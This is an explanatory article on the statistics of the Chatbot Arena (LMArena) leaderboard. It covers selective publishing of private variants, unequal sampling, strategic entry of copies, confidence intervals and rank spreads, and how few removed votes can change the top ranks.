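Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. Each interval extended about 21 points in either direction, and two identical models with errors of that size would differ by about 12 points on average. The experiment still illustrates the problem, because a developer who publishes the higher score exploits this noise. But one pair of copies is little evidence of how large the effect is.

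The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered releasing. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

### Fresh votes

Arena's other defence is that new votes remove the bias. After release, a model keeps meeting new opponents, and those results don't depend on the earlier selection. How quickly this works depends on whether the private votes stay in the score. Suppose a score is 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If Arena kept those votes, the excess would still be about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 1.4 points after 27,000. If Arena used only fresh votes, the selection would cause no bias, but the score would be noisier at first.

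### Unequal sampling, data and removals

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found large differences in how often models appeared. For each company, the researchers took the highest share of one day's contests that any of its models reached:

| Company | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Meta | 18% |
| Reka | 3% |

Taking the highest day exaggerates these shares, since each is based on only 100 to 200 contests. OpenAI's figure comes from 28 February 2025, when GPT-4.5 was new and appeared in 34 of 100 contests. Even so, the difference between 34% and 3% is far too large to be chance.

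Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Under the weights LMArena published in May 2025, a new model would reach 34% only if the weights of all models on the site totaled about 29. The researchers saw more than 60 public models over the three months.

Developers also learn from the contests their models take part in. A company that serves its own model receives every request sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.)

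Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its contests, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because they count different models as open. The paper reports that 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data. Adding the open-weight models, which it counts separately, brings the share to 38.6%.

To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different amounts of it. An AI judge then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena.

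| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU did not improve. Arena fairly pointed out that no person voted in this experiment, so it does not show that a model would gain as much on the live site. The result still suggests that a developer with more Arena data can tune a model to the site's requests. Also, 7.3% of the requests that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

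The paper's fourth complaint is about the removal of models. Of 243 public models, 205 took part in ten or fewer contests on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The paper describes all 205 as silent removals, but its breakdown by licence suggests that 205 is the total number of inactive models and that about 170 of them were missing from the official list. The rate was 88% to 89% for open models and 80% for proprietary ones.

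The paper also simulated what happens when visitors' requests change after a model leaves. With four models and two kinds of task, model D usually lost to B on the first task but beat it 80% of the time on the second. When D left before the second task became common, its score stayed too low and the ranking of all four models changed. Arena's real requests have also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

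### Who could test privately

*The Leaderboard Illusion* says an unstated policy let preferred companies test many variants privately. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

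Both accounts can be partly true, because a rule can be open to all developers while only some know how far they can use it. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which implies that the existing policy did not. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena also sells evaluations to developers it ranks.

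### What Arena has changed since

Under LMArena's policy of May 2025, every developer could test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025.

On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that it had tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many variants the developer had tried. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena doesn't specify how many that is. Readers can learn from the tag that a score may change, but not how many other variants the developer tested.

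Arena has also tried to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case, in which Meta advertised the score of a customised version. A developer that wants a score published at an early release on Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

The paper made five recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted one.

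| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena shares those results privately |
| Set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
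| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every model removed | A public list of retired models |

Outsiders also have less data to check the scores with than LMArena once promised. In May 2025, it committed to publishing all the votes behind its public leaderboard from that July. By April 2026, Arena's policy was to release "a fraction of the data".

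### Entering copies in public

Publishing every score would stop developers from hiding bad results, but not from entering the same model several times. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that doing so can benefit a developer even when the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right and all voters share the same preferences. Copies have a separate effect when voters' preferences differ.

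Hays and colleagues identify two effects of adding a copy of a model. The first, which they call the lottery-ticket effect, is that the copy gets its own votes and so gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. The second is that the copy becomes a new opponent for the other models, which can move any model's score slightly up or down. This second effect shrinks as votes accumulate and more models enter.

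Their theorem applies to a developer who wants to rank first on certain leaderboards, such as the overall one or one for open-weight models. The model must have a real chance of winning at least one leaderboard the developer cares about, and there must be a real chance that none of the developer's models wins that leaderboard. Adding a copy of the model then raises the developer's expected success, provided the field is large enough and each pairing has enough votes. A copy doesn't help if the model has no chance of winning or is already certain to win.

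A developer can raise its chance of coming first by entering several copies of its model. If 20 developers enter one model each and all the models are equally good, each developer has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 24, or about 21%.

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to simulate votes, giving every pairing the leaderboard's average number of votes. They added between one and five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank among the copies.

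Some models rose seven or more places with just one copy. On the leaderboards for coding, expert requests and longer conversations, which each had fewer than 30 votes per pairing, some models gained about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the text leaderboard, which had more votes per pairing. Models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing.

Models in the middle gain most because their scores are crowded together. Hays and colleagues note that the top model would beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That gap is 56 Elo points over 19 places, or about three points per place, so a little luck can move a model past several others.

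A developer would probably find this harder to do on Arena today than in the simulations, where the platform accepts every copy and collects a full set of votes for it. But the simulations also make Arena look better in one respect, because real votes depart slightly from the formula.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the incentive. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the platform fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual. It then lowers some of them:

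corrected score of a model = the lowest fitted score among that model and all models its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer enters two copies of one model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. By luck, one copy scores 1,510 and the other 1,490. If copy 1 scored 1,510, both scores stand. If copy 1 scored 1,490, the platform lowers copy 2's score to 1,490. Either way, the developer's best score is copy 1's score, the same as if it had entered only copy 1. Under the usual method, its best score would be 1,510 in both cases.

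The platform doesn't need to know which models are copies, which is useful because it often can't inspect a company's model, and a developer could disguise a copy with small changes.

Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain at most a small amount by entering extra copies of a model, and that this limit shrinks as votes accumulate. In the simulations, the average gain from copies fell to about zero, though a few models still rose by up to two places because the copy changed the set of competing models. If developers rank their own models correctly, the method also never increases the largest error in the scores. The resulting rankings were closer to the true order than the usual ones, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

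But a developer may have reasons to submit a false ranking. Suppose its best closed model has a true score of 1,500 and its best open-weight model 1,490. If the closed model is unlucky and scores 1,480, an honest ranking would lower the open-weight model to 1,480 too, and it could lose first place among open-weight models. If the closed model has no chance of leading the overall table, the developer would do better to rank the open-weight model first.

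One variant of the method applies the correction separately on each leaderboard, using only the models listed there. Developers then have no reason to misreport, but the same two models could appear in opposite orders on two leaderboards, which might confuse readers. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking whenever the confidence intervals of two models don't overlap, so with enough votes it gives the right order even if the developer's ranking is wrong.

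Developers may also not know which of their models is best. Hays and colleagues suggest developers could find out through private testing, if the platform leaves the private votes out of the public score. Arena's preliminary tag does not meet that condition if the earlier votes are still used to fit the public score.

The harder problem is that the proofs assume all models enter together, while on Arena they arrive throughout the year. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, and keep entering new copies until one scored high by chance. If the developer ranked each new copy above its earlier ones, the correction would never lower the newest copy's score. Hays and colleagues leave this case to future work.

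## How firmly a published rank is established

Chance variation in the votes makes each score uncertain, even if every entrant is genuine and every result counts, so Arena publishes a margin of error. On 18 November 2026, it listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,526 ± 10 points and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,522 ± 5, where ± marks a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected new votes many times and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, which is the score that unlimited votes of the same kind would give.

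### Two ways to calculate the interval

The bootstrap estimates how much the scores vary by chance. The analyst makes a copy of the record by drawing votes from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the copy has as many votes as the original. Some votes appear several times and others not at all. The analyst refits the scores to hundreds of such copies and takes the middle 95% of each system's scores as its interval.

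In the worked example, A won 40 of its 60 contests with B, a lead of 120 points. In about 95% of resampled copies of these results, A would win between 33 and 47 contests, giving it a lead of 35 to 223 points.

Arena used the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a direct formula because refitting millions of votes so many times took too much computing. (LMSYS had already chosen such a formula in its 2024 paper, because it gave narrower intervals in large samples.) For the gap between two models, with p as the fitted chance of winning, the standard version is

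variance of the gap = (sum over votes of (result − p)²) / (sum over votes of p × (1 − p))²

The numerator measures how widely the votes scatter around the prediction, and the denominator measures how sharply the likelihood curves at its peak. For A and B, the numerator is 13.3 and the denominator is 13.3², so the variance is 0.075, the same as the resistance of their link in the comparison graph. The variance and the resistance agree whenever the Bradley-Terry formula is right. With many models the calculation uses matrices, and statisticians call it the sandwich estimate because the scatter term sits between two copies of the curvature term.

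The sandwich estimate measures the scatter instead of assuming it, so it also works when the votes don't follow the formula. For example, if 30% of the votes between two equal models are ties, each tie counts as half a win and adds no scatter, so the interval should be about 16% narrower than the simple formula gives. The estimate also handles reweighting, which widened Arena's intervals, because it treats a vote with a weight of six as one vote rather than six separate votes.

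LMSYS checked the intervals on simulated votes, for which it knew the true strengths. The intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models.

For a model that mostly meets well-measured opponents of similar strength, the interval extends roughly 681/√n points either way, where n is its number of votes. The formula gives 10.4 points for Carbon, which had 4,273 votes, and 4.7 for Argon, which had 20,779. Arena's published figures are 10 and 5.

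### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval measures only the chance variation in which votes were drawn from the same source. If a developer published the variant that scored highest by luck out of several, both methods would put an interval of the usual width around a score that was too high. If additivity fails, the interval surrounds the score produced by this schedule, and another schedule may produce a different score.

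The source of the votes also changes. LMSYS expected its early users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose requests might not resemble those of businesses. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it noted that these chats contained longer and harder requests, with more coding. It also left out chats where the visitor skipped the vote, so none of the new votes were ties. The extra votes narrowed the intervals but also changed what the scores measured, and the intervals don't reflect the size of that change.

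The published intervals are too narrow if they treat repeated votes from one person as independent. Suppose each voter casts 50 votes, and any two of a voter's votes have a correlation of 0.02 because they reflect the same taste. The variance is then 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as large as for independent votes, so the true interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the published one. An analyst could allow for this by resampling whole voters instead of single votes.

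In January 2024, Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. At that rate, the same correlation would add only about 3% to the variance. But a few users may have voted much more often than average, and Arena's FAQ says visitors may vote as many times as they like.

Careless votes pull win rates towards 50%, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this. LMSYS had two experts re-judge contests between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B. The experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo 89% and 87% of the time, compared with 81% for users.

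### Filtering the votes

Arena removes some votes before it fits the scores. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it keeps on each of the most frequent 0.5% of requests, counting only exact repeats, and this discards about 10% of all votes. Arena also uses an AI classifier to remove chats in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, which account for less than 4% of votes.

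These filters deal with repeated requests, not repeated voters. Arena's September 2025 filter for anomalous voters comes closer to the second problem, though Arena describes it only as removing people whose votes look arbitrary. LMSYS published a test of this type in 2024. It gives each vote a p-value, which is roughly the share of earlier votes on the same pairing that were at least as favourable to the second model. If the second model usually wins 10% of the time and the user picks it, the p-value is about 0.1. The test then combines a user's votes into

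M = −2 × (sum of the logarithms of the p-values)

A user whose ten votes each have a p-value of 0.1 gets an M of 46. The limit for ten votes is 35 at the stricter of the two settings LMSYS tried, so the test would flag this user.

LMSYS tried the test on 25 users it had picked by hand as anomalous, such as one who typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one ordinary user. The 90% that LMSYS reports as the true positive rate is the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The test missed nearly half of the anomalous users because, LMSYS explains, many of them behaved normally some of the time.

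Arena has kept adjusting its filters. In January 2026 it began applying them more consistently across all votes. This changed the rankings only slightly, but it could move scores more on leaderboards with few votes.

### Rank spread

Since November 2025 Arena has published two things about each model's position. One is its place in the order of scores, and the other is its rank spread, the range of places that the intervals allow. LMArena defines the ends of the spread for a model M as

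best rank = 1 + (number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end)

worst rank = 1 + (number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end)

The best rank assumes that M's true score is at the top of its interval and that every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the reverse. These were the top ten on 18 November 2026:

| Place | Model | Votes | Interval | Rank spread |
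|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,273 | 1,516–1,536 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 20,779 | 1,517–1,527 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 12,696 | 1,505–1,517 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15,793 | 1,501–1,513 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 45,469 | 1,500–1,508 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,375 | 1,500–1,506 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 20,511 | 1,497–1,507 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64,260 | 1,497–1,505 | 3–14 |
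| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62,675 | 1,493–1,501 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 26,806 | 1,492–1,502 | 4–21 |

No model's lower end is above Carbon's upper end of 1,536, so Carbon's best rank is 1. Argon and Muse Wonder have upper ends above Carbon's lower end of 1,516, so its worst rank is 3. Claude Opus 5.5 can't do better than third, because Carbon and Argon both have lower ends above 1,513. (A few of the other spreads depend on decimals that the rounded table hides.)

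Three models could therefore be first. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, treated Carbon and Argon as joint first because their four-point difference was within the margin of error.

Before November 2025, Arena published only the best rank in each model's spread, which favored models with few votes. Under that rule, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 1,485 points from 3,995 votes, would have ranked 9th, ahead of the same company's Kimi K3, which would have ranked 11th with 1,487 points from 41,402 votes. The current system ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro 24th, with a spread of 9–50.

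Spreads are much wider on small leaderboards. On 15 December 2025 the top model on Arena's French leaderboard had 377 votes, an interval of ±33 and a spread of 1–23, and even the model in ninth place could have been first.

### Why an interval for a score is not an interval for a rank

A model's rank depends on every other model's score as well as its own. In November, Claude Fable 5 and a Google model in 34th place had almost the same number of votes, about 46,000, and the same score interval of ±4 points. Fable 5's rank spread covered eight places (3–10), while the Google model's covered 29 (24–52), because scores are closer together further down the table.

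Each interval also has a 5% chance of missing the true score, so among the 422 models on the leaderboard that day, about 21 intervals would miss on average. LMArena's ranking code doesn't widen its intervals to account for the number of models. In its sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a standard error of 3.29 points and an interval of 6.46 points either way, which is 1.96 standard errors, the standard width for a 95% interval on a single score.

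LMSYS pointed out in 2024 that guaranteeing ranks requires confidence intervals that all hold at the same time. With 422 models, a simple correction would roughly double the width of each interval. LMSYS published intervals both with and without its own correction because the corrected ones were so conservative.

Rank spreads are cautious in a different way, because they allow for a model's score being at one end of its interval while all its rivals' scores are at the opposite ends of theirs, which is very unlikely. Checking whether two intervals overlap is also cautious. Argon leads Muse Wonder by 11 points, and their intervals just touch. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is 11 ± √(5² + 6²), or 11 ± 7.8 points, so Argon is very probably better.

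LMArena's definition of a tie is harder to justify. It calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. Carbon's spread is 1–3 and Claude Opus 4.7's is 3–14, so they count as tied, although Carbon leads by 25 points and their intervals are 11 points apart.

Ranks can also move a long way when scores hardly change. On 7 September 2026, according to IT之家, Muse Spark 1.2 was fifth with 1,499 ± 10 points. On 22 November it was fifteenth with 1,493, well inside the earlier interval. It lost seven of the ten places to models that had joined since September, and the other three to models that had been at most five points behind it.

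### How many votes a small lead needs

In the same September ranking, Claude Fable 5 came first with 1,507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505. A two-point lead means the leader would win 50.3% of direct contests. After n direct votes, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 681/√n points either way, so it takes about 116,000 direct votes to narrow the interval to two points either way. Arena's whole text leaderboard received about that many votes every nine days at its November 2026 rate.

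If the two models face the rest of the field instead of each other, each needs twice as many comparisons, because the errors in both scores add to the error in the gap between them.

| Lead in Elo points | Leader's chance of winning | Direct votes | Votes on each model against the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 232,000 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 | 58,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,000 |
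| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| 56 | 58.0% | 150 | 300 |

These numbers are minimums. Even with 116,000 direct votes, a model that is truly two points better has only about a 50% chance of showing a lead larger than the margin of error. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 237,000 votes.

The last row shows the gap between first and twentieth place that Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026. A few hundred votes can establish a gap of that size, but not the order of the 18 models in between. By 18 November the gap had shrunk to 39 points, which corresponds to a 56% win rate for the first-place model against the twentieth.

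Someone choosing between two models that split their contests 50.3% to 49.7% can reasonably choose on price or speed instead of rank, so Arena doesn't necessarily need to collect 116,000 votes on each close pair.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested the firmness of rankings in another way. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

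1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Take the closest pair of models with one inside the top group and one outside it.
3. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them.
4. Remove the votes that do most to close the gap, up to a set limit.
5. Refit the scores to check that the order has really changed, and if it has not, try the next closest pair.

Removing a vote changes a model's score more if the result was surprising. If the fit gives a model a 95% chance of winning a contest, removing a loss moves its score 19 times as far as removing a win would.

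The researchers applied the method to public votes from Arena, to MT-bench (a fixed set of 80 questions) and to two sports. The table shows how many votes or games they had to remove to change first place. The last column gives the results under Arena's old best-rank rule, which lets several models share first place, and any change in that group counts.

| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share | Removed to change the group in first place |
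|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | none | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | not tested |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | unclear |
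| ATP tennis | none | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | not tested |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

For MT-bench with an AI judge, the paper's two figures for the last test, 40 votes and 4%, don't match. The method can miss smaller sets, so the true minimums may be lower.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to swap the ranks of two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023 and January 2024. In those votes, the November version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a separate test of the top five, removing three votes swapped the models in fifth and sixth place.

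MT-bench's ranking was the most robust. Huang and colleagues think this is because experts judged its answers and its questions were designed to separate models, while the Arena datasets rely on whatever the public asks and prefers. But the tests don't isolate these causes. MT-bench has only six models, so its leaders may be further apart, and Huang and colleagues also found that rankings flip more easily when scores are close. The version with an AI judge was also fairly robust, though no experts voted, and the basketball ranking was fragile even though its results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

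The main objection is that a near-tie should flip easily. If a model has 5,000 typically informative votes, removing one upset loss of the kind described above raises its score by about 0.17 points. If removing two such votes changes the ranking, its leaders must have been almost exactly tied, which the confidence intervals already show.

The share of votes that would have to be removed to erase a lead is also a misleading measure, because it falls as data accumulate even for a solid lead. If one of two models leads by just enough to be significant at the 95% level in n direct contests, it is ahead by about 1.96 × √n wins, and removing that many of its wins erases the lead. That is 196 wins, or 2%, out of 10,000 contests, but 1,960 wins, or 0.2%, out of a million. The share is smaller still on a large leaderboard, where most votes don't involve the top two models. In November 2026, removing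 about 49 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins against equally strong opponents would have erased its four-point lead. Those wins were 1.1% of Carbon's votes but only 0.0005% of all votes on the leaderboard.

Removing the votes that would change a ranking most does not resemble ordinary error. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each of nine datasets. First place never changed on eight of them. On the ninth, the human votes from Chatbot Arena, the top model kept first place 77 times out of 100.

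Huang and colleagues reply that the two tests measure different things. A confidence interval assumes that the votes are independent draws from one population, but Arena's are not, because the same people judge many requests. Huang and colleagues' test doesn't need that assumption, and it is also more relevant when someone tries to manipulate the ranking, since an attacker's votes are not random. They cite Min and co-authors, who found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks.

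The method can also identify votes worth inspecting. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to review the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, and it judged that neither matched what a typical user would prefer. Deleting such votes would be a mistake unless the operator applied the same rule to every model. Weak models do sometimes win, and a fit that drops only one model's losses to weaker opponents will rate that model too highly.
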